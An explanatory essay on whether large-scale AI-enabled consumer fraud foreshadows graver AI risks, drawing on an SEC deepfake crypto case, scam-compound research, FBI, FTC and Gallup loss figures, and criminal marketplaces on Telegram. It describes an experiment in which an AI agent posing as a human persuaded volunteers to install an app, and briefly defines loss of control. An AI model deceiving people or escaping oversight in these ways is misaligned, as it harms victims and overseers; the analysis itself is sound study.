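# Is mass AI fraud an early warning of larger AI risks?

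## What would it mean for fraud to be an early warning?

Mass AI fraud is large-scale consumer fraud in which AI produces the voice, image, video, text or fake identity that deceives the victim. Typical examples are adverts that use deepfakes (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person), phone calls in a cloned voice, and long chats in which a language model drafts the scammer's messages. In the UK, scams involving AI rose by almost 400% in a year, according to Financial Conduct Authority figures reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026).

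Some people expect harder problems of AI oversight to go the same way as mass AI fraud, where criminals adapted fast, platforms had little reason to stop them, and the authorities responded late. Others reply that fraud is too unlike a catastrophe for anyone to infer much from it. Much of the disagreement comes from what kind of warning people have in mind and how much they think AI contributes to scams.

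### One scam, step by step

In December 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four supposed investment clubs. The details below come from the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) and are allegations, not court findings.

From about January 2024, agents of the clubs advertised on social media, in some cases with deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals. People who responded joined a WhatsApp group, where a "professor" commented on the economy and particular stocks, and an "assistant" dealt with members day to day. Both gave trading tips that they said came from AI "signals", a claim the SEC calls false. Some group members posted screenshots of winning trades, and at least some of them appear to have been part of the scheme.

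The professor then sent people to one of three trading sites, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor. Each showed live crypto prices, accepted orders and displayed a running balance, but no trading took place. Most of the losses came later, when the clubs promoted new coins from companies that did not exist. One investor believed that a $1 million stake in a fictitious satellite company had grown to about $28 million. He also believed that the platform had lent him part of the stake, but that loan was fictitious too.

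Victims paid by bank wire, by handing cash to a courier, or by sending crypto to a wallet that required no identity check. When they tried to withdraw their profits, the platforms demanded repayment of the fictitious loans, and then fees to get the money out before a fictitious SEC investigation froze it. Some people paid again, but none of them got anything back.

Finally, the operators laundered money through at least 27 US bank accounts, and some victims wired funds directly to China, Hong Kong or Indonesia. Crypto moved between blockchains through intermediaries. The SEC puts the total at $14 million or more over roughly a year, which makes this a mid-sized case.

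Scammers use this script in several countries. A warning from New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority (FMA, 2025) describes nearly the same sequence of deepfake advert, WhatsApp group, "mentor" and recommended platform. *Scam alert scammers luring investors onto fake crypto asset trading platforms*, from the Australian regulator ASIC, describes the fake profits and the release fees. The adverts impersonate different people in different countries. *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (Foran, 2026) reports that an 86-year-old woman in Ontario lost more than $900,000 to a scam that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister.

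### Which steps AI changes

AI changes the advert and the chat a good deal. It changes the rest rather little, at least on the evidence so far.

A deepfake lets a scammer fake an endorsement from someone who would not have given one, even for money. Scammers can also easily make several versions, test them and keep whichever draws the most clicks. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, found the same method used with Thai news presenters, the Greek finance minister and government figures in Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus, all in cases added to one database over three months.

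The best evidence on the chat comes from romance-baiting, a neighbouring kind of fraud in which the scammer spends weeks posing as a friend or lover before proposing an investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, many of them survivors of trafficking. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% only made first contact and built trust, which is scripted work done in text. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, polish tone, and draft replies from a victim's chat history.

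The same team tested whether a model could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. The sample was small, and a professional scammer might well have done better than the human partners, who were university staff with six hours of training. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that building trust through chat requires a person.

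Cost held back full automation in 2025. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. Using AI to build the trading site would not have saved much either, since one survivor had heard that a copied platform, including its source code, sold for a little over $200. Senior staff handled the final extraction of money themselves because they did not trust a machine with it.

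The laundering industry, too, existed without AI. The European network that police broke up in late 2025 had call centres as well as fake platforms, according to Riehle's *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled*. Eurojust's *Decisive actions against cryptocurrency scammers earning over EUR 600 million* puts the amount the network laundered at about €600 million.

The only real AI that the SEC identifies in the Morocoin case is in the adverts. Any figure for money lost to "AI fraud" therefore reflects both what AI can do and how easily money crosses borders once someone has agreed to send it.

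### What the warning would be about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, covers four larger risks that matter here. In AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, attackers use models to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In biological misuse, a model gives a novice the expert laboratory instructions needed to make a weapon. Large-scale manipulation means using AI to shift what many people believe or do, for the benefit of whoever runs the campaign. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

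Harm from AI-generated media is well documented, while the case for some of the graver AI risks rests more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act badly if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Fraud is appealing as a proxy because it is already widespread, and if it did foreshadow the other risks, governments could act sooner with less guesswork.

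### Indicators, warning shots and near misses

People use "early warning" for at least three different things.

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest does, and so helps to forecast it, whether or not the change alarms anyone. For example, the number of building permits rises before the number of finished houses does.

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of catastrophe, that shows a greater danger and may prompt action. A glossary entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term much more strictly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse by making people worry about the next one. No amount of consumer fraud could be a warning shot in that sense. The entry uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, and "fire alarm" for a sign that creates common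 knowledge of the danger, so that everyone knows that everyone else has seen it too. It also notes that people use these terms interchangeably.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Safety engineers value near misses because they can learn from them without anyone being seriously harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, includes near misses alongside actual harms. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system, and an issue as a harm that has yet to happen or come to light. In aviation, by contrast, an event is classed as an accident rather than an incident if it involves injury, death or sufficient damage.

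Mass AI fraud could be a leading indicator. It is not a near miss, because the victims do lose their money. A transfer that a bank clerk stops in time would be a near miss. Mass fraud also doesn't fit well as a warning shot, because the losses are private and steady, and there is no single day on which everyone sees it happen.

### Three claims that stand or fall separately

The statement that fraud is an early warning bundles together three claims.

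The capability claim is that fraud shows early what AI lets attackers do. Scammers need no licence or laboratory, they have strong incentives to try new tools, and a tool that works brings in money within weeks. If the claim is right, what scammers can do with AI this year is a guide to what more dangerous people will do with it later.

The institutional claim is that the response to fraud shows how companies and governments will handle harder AI problems. The things to watch are platforms' incentives, enforcement lag and displacement. Enforcement lag is the time from the first public evidence of a harm to a binding action against those responsible. Displacement happens when one route closes and criminals move to another tool, platform, country or victim group, which can make a crackdown look more successful than it was.

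The alarm claim is that harm from fraud will itself move people to act on larger risks. This is a claim about public opinion and politics, and people disagree about whether warning shots of any size have that effect.

Each of these claims could be true even if the others are false. Suppose deepfakes turn out to be an excellent guide to how persuasive AI can be, but governments treat biological weapons with an urgency they never brought to fake adverts. Then the capability claim is true, at least for manipulation, but the institutional claim is false. Or suppose AI adds almost nothing to what scammers could already do. The institutional claim could still be true, because a platform that profits from a dishonest advert does so whether or not AI made the video.

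The alarm claim is in tension with the institutional one. If fraud frightened people into building better oversight, the slow response to fraud would be a poor guide to how they would respond to later risks. Anyone who fully accepts both claims has to explain why the response would still be slow after people had learned from fraud.

### Four tests of an indicator

A useful indicator changes before the outcome occurs, shares a cause with it, can be measured consistently, and would look different if the outcome were not going to happen.

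*It changes before the outcome.* A measure of fraud has to change before the larger harm occurs, and somebody has to see the change in time. It is not enough that fraud is already here and the worst of the larger risks are not. The Morocoin scheme started in January 2024 and the SEC filed suit in December 2025, so anyone tracking lawsuits would have learned of it nearly two years after it began. Prices for scam tools, or accounts from insiders, might show a change much sooner.

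*It shares a cause with the outcome.* A falling barometer helps predict storms because low pressure helps cause them. For the capability claim, the shared cause would have to be a specific ability of AI models. Atherton describes the dominant pattern in recent incidents as "industrialized plausibility", meaning that realistic content is cheap to make, widely distributed and poorly checked. That links fraud more closely to manipulation than to biological misuse, because a fake video only has to convince someone for a few minutes, while instructions for growing a pathogen have to be correct.

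*People can measure it consistently.* This is hard to do with incident counts, partly because each incident counts once, however large the loss. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers 5,000 Swedish investors who reportedly lost 500 million kronor to deepfake adverts, and another covers the owner of a play school in India who reportedly lost about $1,080 to a cloned voice. McGregor and colleagues proposed filing near-identical events as "variants" of a single incident, which saves the editors work but means that the count also depends on what they judge to be identical. Totals in money have a different weakness. Rare, very large losses make up much of the sum, so a few victims like the woman in Ontario can shift a year's figure.

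*It would look different if the outcome were not coming.* People skip this test more than any other. It is easiest to see with numbers, so the example below uses invented ones.

Say that the question is whether oversight of some harder AI risk will be slow, and that before looking at fraud the chance is 50%. Now suppose that if oversight of the harder risk is going to be slow, there is a 90% chance of seeing slow enforcement against fraud. If it is not going to be slow, there is still a 60% chance, because fraud enforcement is often slow anyway: the suspects are abroad, the sums are scattered and the police have other work. Enforcement against fraud then turns out to be slow. By Bayes' rule the new probability is

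(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

Slow fraud enforcement fits the pessimist's story very well, but observing it raises the estimate by only ten points. The shift depends on the ratio between its 90% chance if the pessimist is right and its 60% chance if oversight works. If the second chance were 10%, the same observation would raise the estimate to 90%.

On the same invented numbers, a country that dealt with AI fraud quickly would be more informative than another that did not. Fast enforcement against fraud has a 10% chance if oversight of the harder risk is going to be slow and a 40% chance if it is not, so seeing it would cut the estimated chance of slow oversight from 50% to 20%.

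After the first country with slow fraud enforcement, each further one adds very little evidence, because the same few platforms carry the adverts in most of them and the money leaves by similar routes. If each country were an independent observation, ten slow ones would raise the estimate from 50% to about 98%.

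## How much fraud uses AI, and is it rising?

Nobody knows how much fraud uses AI, because only the scammers could say whether they used it. The closest thing to an official count comes from complaints that victims of online crime in the United States file with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to include a figure for AI.

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (about 2.2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (about 4.3% of the total). The average loss was about $40,000 for complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 across all complaints.

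These numbers don't show that AI plays a small part in fraud, or that it roughly doubles the damage when scammers use it.

### What "AI related" means

The FBI counts a complaint as AI related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the scammer used AI. The count would have included a complaint from a Morocoin investor who mentioned the supposed AI "signals", or from someone who wrongly suspected a cloned voice.

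The count probably misses far more cases than it wrongly includes. People who spot a deepfake early usually don't fall for the scam, and victims who never spot it have no reason to mention AI. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from this that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't prove that, since some of the other scams may not have used AI.

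Evidence from the scammers' side makes the FBI's reading more plausible. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked used ChatGPT at work, yet only 2.7% of the FBI's romance complaints and 6% of its investment complaints mention AI. Those 34 people are not a representative sample of the world's scammers, but it is hard to explain so wide a gap unless victims seldom notice AI in a chat, for example when a scammer uses it to translate messages.

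The label also covers more than consumer fraud, including 1,764 complaints of extortion, 763 of harassment or stalking, and 135 of business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into wiring money. Phone calls in the cloned voice of a relative in distress, probably the best-known kind of AI scam, account for little of the reported losses. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025.

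### Why the average loss is higher

Most of the difference in average losses comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams make up about 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints, and they are expensive, with an average loss of about $118,500. All other complaints average about $13,000. If complaints mentioning AI had these ordinary averages and differed only in how many were about investments, their overall average would be

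0.195 × $118,500 + 0.805 × $13,000 ≈ $33,600.

So the mix of crimes alone accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between $21,000 and $40,000. Within individual crimes, the remaining differences in average loss do not all go in the same direction. These averages are the FBI's losses divided by its complaint counts.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss where AI is mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
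|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $118,500 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $15,600 | $19,500 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $123,000 |

Language models ought to help most with romance scams, which depend on long conversations. Yet the average loss is lower when the victim mentions AI. This doesn't mean AI makes romance scams less profitable, because with 626 complaints a few large transfers can change the average a lot, and the comparison group includes many cases where the scammer used AI without the victim noticing.

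Cause and effect could also run the other way, with large losses making victims more likely to mention AI. Someone who has lost $500,000 may spend weeks working out what happened, read about deepfakes and put AI in the complaint, while someone who has lost $200 probably won't bother.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The types in the AI table add up to only 13,496 complaints, so about 40% of the complaints that mention AI aren't listed under any type, compared with about 24% of all complaints.

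Measuring the losses AI caused would require estimating how much the same victims would have lost if the scammer had worked without it. Some would have fallen for a hand-written message or an ordinary fake advert and lost just as much, while others would have ignored it. Complaints don't contain this information, however carefully the FBI labels them.

The figures also don't show a trend, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024. Even a second year of data will be hard to interpret. If the count doubles in 2026, scammers may be using AI more, or victims may have become better at recognising it and more willing to blame it. The near-400% rise that the Financial Conduct Authority gives for the UK is uncertain for the same reason, if it is based on what victims report.

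### Losses rose fast before generative AI spread

Records of total fraud losses go back much further. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports from consumers, companies and other agencies. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The table shows yearly totals from the FTC and the FBI. The FTC totals for 2019 and 2020 come from FTC (2021), and the 2024 total comes from FTC (2025).

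| Year | FTC, reported fraud losses | FBI, reported internet crime losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8 billion | – |
| 2020 | $3.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and cheap, convincing voice and video tools spread after that. Reported fraud losses have grown more slowly in percentage terms since then. The FTC's total grew about 2.7-fold from 2020 to 2022 and about 1.8-fold in the next three years, while the FBI's grew about 2.5-fold and then 2-fold. In dollars, the FBI's total has risen slightly faster since 2022, by about $3.5 billion a year compared with $3 billion before. The rise also began well before the pandemic. The House Financial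 Services Committee (2026) puts the increase in losses reported to the FTC at 1,800% since 1997.

This makes total losses a poor measure of AI's effect, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect. The surge of 2020 to 2022 might have faded by itself, and AI might then have kept losses rising. Growth in the FBI's total did pick up again, from 21% in 2023 to 33% in 2024, before slowing to 26% in 2025. But the yearly totals would look much the same whether AI had replaced an older cause of growth or the older causes had continued.

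By a rough calculation, fraud that the FBI labels as AI-related could explain at most about a fifth of the latest rise in reported losses. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, and $893 million of the 2025 losses were labeled as AI-related. The estimate of a fifth assumes that all $893 million was new in 2025 and that none of it would have been lost without AI. Both assumptions are far too generous. AI could have driven most of the increase only if most AI fraud carries no AI label. That may well be true, but the argument then depends on fraud that the FBI has not identified as AI fraud.

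The FTC (2025) found that fraud losses rose 25% in 2024 even though the number of reports stayed level. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, as one would expect if AI had made scams more convincing. But the FTC had recorded an equal rise, from 23% in 2019 to 34% in 2020, before scammers had these AI tools. Part of that earlier rise may have come from a change in who was reporting, because the FTC also began to include the FBI's complaints in 2020.

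Other parts of the rise can be explained without AI. The FTC attributes the rise largely to a sharp increase in the number of people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Consumer watchdogs have also seen people become more willing to admit losing money, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* (2026). If so, part of the increase is fraud that was already happening but went unreported.

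Even the size of the increase depends on the starting figure. The FTC testified that the rise since 2020 was nearly 430%, but it is about 380% when measured from the $3.3 billion the agency published at the time.

The FTC and FBI totals also overlap, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI's IC3. Adding them would count some losses twice, and the rise in both is weaker evidence that fraud is increasing than two separate sources would provide. They also cover somewhat different losses, since the FBI's total includes about $3 billion that businesses lost to email compromise, along with losses from hacking.

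### A survey, and how a few answers can move it

Complaint counts leave out victims who don't report. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) avoids this problem by surveying 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 about scams in the previous year. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, so a stolen card number did not count unless someone had tricked the victim. The survey's funders included banks, telecoms companies and Meta.

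Gallup found that 5.8% of adults said a scammer had taken money from them personally in 2025, and that they had lost $4,371 on average. Multiplying both figures by the adult population gives the headline estimate:

0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

The percentage of victims is fairly reliable, but the average loss is not, because a few very large losses make up much of the total. For the broader group of scams that respondents described, including those that affected someone else in the household, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578. According to Gallup's summary, 56% of these scams cost $500 or less.

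Only about 300 of the people surveyed had lost money themselves. If one more of them had lost $300,000 instead of a few hundred dollars, the average loss would have risen by about $1,000 and the national estimate by more than $15 billion. Gallup gives a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion for the national estimate, so repeating the survey a year later might not be able to show a 50% rise in losses.

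Gallup describes $68 billion as a minimum because it asked each household only about the scam that cost it the most and did not count money that scammers took from children or teenagers. Sampling error could still have made the figure too high.

People told Gallup that 12% of the scams they described involved AI or a deepfake, more than five times the share of FBI complaints that mention AI. A likely reason is that Gallup asked everyone directly about AI, while the FBI's label depends on AI coming up in the complaint. But Gallup relied on respondents' judgement and warns that AI can be hard to detect, so the 12% includes only scams in which somebody noticed or suspected AI.

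The 12% figure is the share of scams that used AI, so we can't take 12% of the $68 billion lost to scams and conclude that AI fraud cost Americans $8 billion. The amount could be far lower if most of the AI scams were fake shopping adverts that cost people $80 each, or far higher if they were mostly investment scams. The survey also can't show how often AI scams succeed, because people were asked about AI only when somebody had lost money.

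### One number multiplied by seven

The largest widely quoted figure for 2025 comes from *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. The paper puts the "true" cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion, which is the FBI's $20.877 billion multiplied by 7.1.

The multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, which found that about 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to law enforcement. Dividing one by 0.14 gives 7.1. The Consumer Federation of America calls this conservative, because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% or 5%, which would imply multiplying by 20 or more.

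The Federation calculates its estimate by multiplying the FBI's total by a fixed number, so both rose by 25.8% between 2024 and 2025. The Federation's estimate therefore adds no further evidence that losses are rising.

The method has a more serious problem as a measure of how much fraud uses AI, because 14% is a share of victims, not money. People who lose a lot are much more likely to report it. Gallup found that victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 3% of scams costing under $125, but about 20% of those costing $2,000 or more.

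Suppose, for example, that 900 people lose $100 each and 100 people lose $10,000 each, for a true total of $1.09 million. At Gallup's reporting rates, 27 people in the first group and 20 in the second would report their losses, for a reported total of $202,700. Because only 47 of the 1,000 people reported, someone using the Federation's method would multiply that total by about 21 and get $4.3 million. This is about four times the true total, because most of the unreported losses were small.

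Another error could offset some of this. The 14% covers reports to any law enforcement agency, and many people who tell the local police never file a complaint with the FBI. It is not clear which error is larger. The Federation's figure is above the top of Gallup's interval, but it also includes business losses, which Gallup did not ask about.

The Consumer Federation of America applies the same multiplier of 7.1 to AI fraud, turning the FBI's $893 million into $6.3 billion. The multiplier allows for victims who never complain, but not for those who complain without realising that AI was involved. It also scales up complaints that mention AI when the scammer used none. In its press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Federation writes that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but that sum is already part of the $148 billion, since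 the FBI's AI complaints are a subset of all its complaints.

Official estimates that adjust for unreported fraud are no more precise. The FTC estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. Estimates for older adults alone, in a separate FTC report (2025), range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on the method. Because the choice of method can change the estimate eightfold, a 25% yearly rise in the adjusted figure means little unless the method stays the same.

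### A forecast of $40 billion

In 2024, the Center for Financial Services at Deloitte, a consulting firm, predicted that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Both figures are for fraud in general, and the 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for that year. Many articles about AI fraud quote the prediction, and people often repeat it as a forecast of losses to AI fraud alone.

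On that reading, the forecast is a little high so far. Steady growth from $12.3 billion to $40 billion means about 34% a year, which would have put losses at roughly $22 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion. To reach $40 billion in 2027, losses would have to grow by about 38% in each of the next two years, compared with 26% in 2025. At 26% a year, they would reach about $33 billion.

Even a correct forecast would have been weak evidence about AI's effect on fraud. The FBI's total grew by about 44% a year between 2020 and 2023, when generative AI was new or not yet available. Continued growth at that rate would bring it to about $53 billion in 2027. Although Deloitte emphasized the dangers of the new technology, its $40 billion forecast implied that fraud would grow more slowly than before. Losses that the FBI has linked to AI come to about 2% of that $40 billion.

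### What incident counts measure

Other evidence comes from counts of AI incidents. The AI Index, an annual review from Stanford University, reports 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% a year. These counts cover every kind of AI harm, from fraud to accidents with self-driving cars. They come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors add cases mainly from news reports and public submissions.

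In one count of the same database for 2025, fraud made up 132 of 346 incidents, or 38%. The two totals for the year, 362 and 346, may differ because editors keep adding older cases or because the counts used different dates or categories.

Both totals are far below the number of AI scams. In 2025, the FBI's complaint system, which mainly serves the United States, received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI, about 170 times the database's worldwide count of fraud incidents. The comparison isn't exact, since one incident can cover thousands of victims. But if the database includes so few cases, a change in how editors select them could easily affect its totals more than a change in how many occur.

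Fraud's share of the incidents added to the database fell from 38% in 2025 to 18% (27 of 148) between May and July 2026, mostly because the database added more incidents of other kinds. At a yearly rate, the 27 fraud cases come to 108, not far below the 132 for 2025, while total additions were arriving much faster than in 2025. Additions are also counted from the date an editor files a case, which may be months after the scam. The figures therefore give no reason to think that fraudsters were giving up on AI.

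Atherton, an editor of the database, warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what the editors were researching. Someone who comes across a deepfake advert of one finance minister may look for others, find four more in a week and file them all. To a reader, this would look like a sudden wave of attacks on finance ministers, even though the adverts might have been running for a year. The same can happen with a country or language, depending on which ones the editors can search.

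News coverage also skews counts of reported incidents. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a prime minister than a clumsy voice clone that costs someone $300. As AI scams become more ordinary, journalists may report only the largest, so the number of reported incidents could fall while the number of victims rises. When a new technique is in fashion, reported incidents can rise even if the number of victims doesn't.

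The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes the categories more consistent than if each reader drew up their own. But the tracker and the AI Index both rely on the reports that the database's editors selected, so if both show a rise, that should count as a single piece of evidence.

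The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a far more automated incident monitor. Software collects news articles, identifies those that describe an AI incident or hazard, and groups articles that seem to cover the same event. This keeps the count from depending on a few editors' interests, but makes it sensitive to how journalists write.

A local newspaper might publish a general article about scams in which a police officer warns about cloned voices and a reader recalls a call she received two years ago. Because the article mentions AI, a harm and a victim, the software can log it as an incident on the day of publication, even though the article describes no scam from that day. If another paper publishes a similar article with a different victim, the software may count it as a separate incident.

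Publicity about fraud could therefore raise the count even if fraud stayed level. In June 2026, for example, US agencies ran a two-week public campaign about imposter scams, which the FTC (2026) promoted with its latest loss figures. Campaigns like this prompt local news stories, and one added paragraph on voice cloning can make a story look like a report of AI harm. A researcher could check for this by counting how many entries in a sample have an identifiable victim, date and use of AI.

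### Level, trend and AI's share

The data show that fraud is a large problem. Americans reported losses of $16 billion to $21 billion in 2025, depending on the agency, and Gallup's interval suggests that the full cost to adults was at least $33 billion. Some reported amounts may be wrong, but so many victims don't report their losses that the official totals are not seriously exaggerated.

Reported losses also rose every year from 2020 to 2025 in both agencies' figures. It is uncertain how much of the increase is new fraud and how much is better reporting. The United States has only one year of official figures on AI fraud, which is not enough to show a trend. Scammers' use of AI has probably increased, but none of these sources measures how fast.

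AI's share is the least certain of the three. The 2.2% and 12% both depend on what victims noticed, so they are not lower and upper limits. AI could have written or translated at least one message in well over half of scams. The share of losses that would not have happened without AI could be much smaller, and no survey or complaint system has tried to measure it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe the harm is remain limited. Thousands of documented cases prove that criminals are using AI for fraud, but they don't establish how common this is.

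This makes the capability claim weaker than the size of the losses suggests. That claim links fraud to later dangers through AI's abilities, so the useful measurement is what AI adds to a scam, and total losses are a poor measure of that. Controlled tests such as the week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues come closer, though they are small. The institutional claim doesn't depend on AI's share of fraud, and companies and governments have had yearly evidence of rising losses since at least 2020.

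## How do fraudsters adapt to defences, and does AI make them faster?

When a bank, platform or AI developer introduces a defence, scammers try variations until one gets through, then use it until someone blocks it. They can do this without understanding the defence, just by noticing which adverts still run and which victims still pay.

Successful tactics spread because large scam operations are run like businesses. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff refined the scripts, and some managers handed out collections of AI prompts that had worked. Scammers outside the compounds can buy tools from vendors who serve many gangs.

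In the best-documented recent adaptation, a huge criminal marketplace was replaced within weeks of its closure. AI seems to have contributed very little.

### A marketplace and its successors

Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on the messaging app Telegram, opened in 2021. Its merchants sold stolen data, fake investment sites and money-laundering services to scam gangs. Criminals can't sue each other, so Huione took deposits from merchants and used them to compensate customers who didn't get what they paid for. At least $31 billion passed through it, according to RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain-tracing firm Elliptic. Silk Road, an earlier criminal market, handled $216 million.

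In May 2025, FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, began cutting Huione's parent group off from the US financial system. Telegram then banned thousands of Huione's channels, and Huione announced it was closing. Its merchants moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee. By late June, the money flowing into Tudou matched Huione's volume before the ban, according to Elliptic data in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

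The move was quick partly because Huione had prepared for it. *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Huione bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, five months before the ban. Merchants therefore had another marketplace to move to, and their customers knew where to find them.

Telegram banned another market, Xinbi Guarantee, at the same time as Huione. Xinbi opened new channels within days, and Telegram left them up. Robinson writes that when Telegram was asked why, it said it had decided to stop prohibiting these markets because they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Xinbi's survival is therefore weak evidence of criminal ingenuity, because Telegram didn't enforce the ban.

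Within weeks, more than 30 markets were competing to replace Huione and win over its vendors, according to *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026). Trade on Telegram dipped briefly and then grew larger than before the bans, according to an Elliptic analysis reported by Wired and quoted in Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. At that point, Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month.

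Tudou closed in January 2026 after pressure from Chinese police. Much of its trade moved to Xinbi, and three smaller rivals each claimed to have bought its assets. One of them took over Tudou's channels, renamed them and kept more than 570,000 members.

In September 2026, the US government sanctioned Xinbi, seized $52.8 million in crypto and obtained a court warrant for its Telegram channels (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). Xinbi's administrators responded by announcing a switch to a digital currency that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch, but that the sanctions would make this very hard.

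This action was broader than the 2025 bans. Xinbi had started moving merchants to a different messaging app around June 2025, according to IANS's *US sanctions Chinese-language scam hub* (2026). The Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, the developers of that app and the developers of Xinbi's payment app. FinCEN has also proposed extending its Huione ban to any successor company, so that Huione could not avoid the ban by changing its name.

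The dollar totals here are rough. The Treasury says Xinbi has processed more than $24 billion, while *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026), from TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing services, gives more than $36 billion. TRM Labs puts incoming money at $17 billion, so its larger figure probably includes outgoing money too. Much of the press coverage relies on one company, Elliptic.

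The direction of the change is more certain than its size. TRM Labs found in its own data that Huione's volume fell by nearly 100% and that Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025. Neither firm measured how many scams the bans prevented while merchants were moving.

Vendors on these markets sell deepfake tools, but Huione's merchants could have switched to Tudou just as fast without AI. The move required a chat app, a crypto wallet and customers willing to follow them.

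### Adverts that look harmless to reviewers

Advertising companies check where an advert leads before they run it. Many scammers get past this check with cloaking software, which shows a harmless page to visitors who look like reviewers and the scam to likely victims.

Infoblox, a network security company, and Confiant, which screens online adverts, studied how criminals use one commercial ad-tracking program to cloak sites. Over four months from October 2025, they found about 15,500 domains being used maliciously. Investment scams were the largest category, and other criminals spread malware.

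Infoblox describes many separate groups using a common technique, and only some of them used AI. But the AI Incident Database's title for the case, as given in Atherton's roundup, misleadingly describes them as a single AI-themed scam network across 15,500 domains.

Where criminals did use AI, it made both the scam adverts and the harmless pages that disguised them easier to produce. One group made adverts with deepfake news anchors and matched them to each country's language, currency and news. Another hid its scams behind AI-generated pages about shoes, pillows and board games. Neither group needed AI for the cloaking, and well-known criminal groups had already used the same tracking program for years.

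Infoblox and Confiant also tested whether complaints helped. From August 2025 they reported more than a hundred domains to the program's maker, which responded quickly and cancelled the accounts of over a dozen criminal groups. The maker says these groups "stay down". If so, some scammers do give up a tool when they lose access to it, although the maker might not know if they switched to a competitor's program.

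The maker has less power over criminals who never bought a licence. Several groups, including malware distributors, ran illicit copies, so the maker had no customer account to cancel. There were also few reports, equal to roughly 1% of the number of domains found, although cancelling one account may have shut down many domains.

### What scammers do after an AI developer bans them

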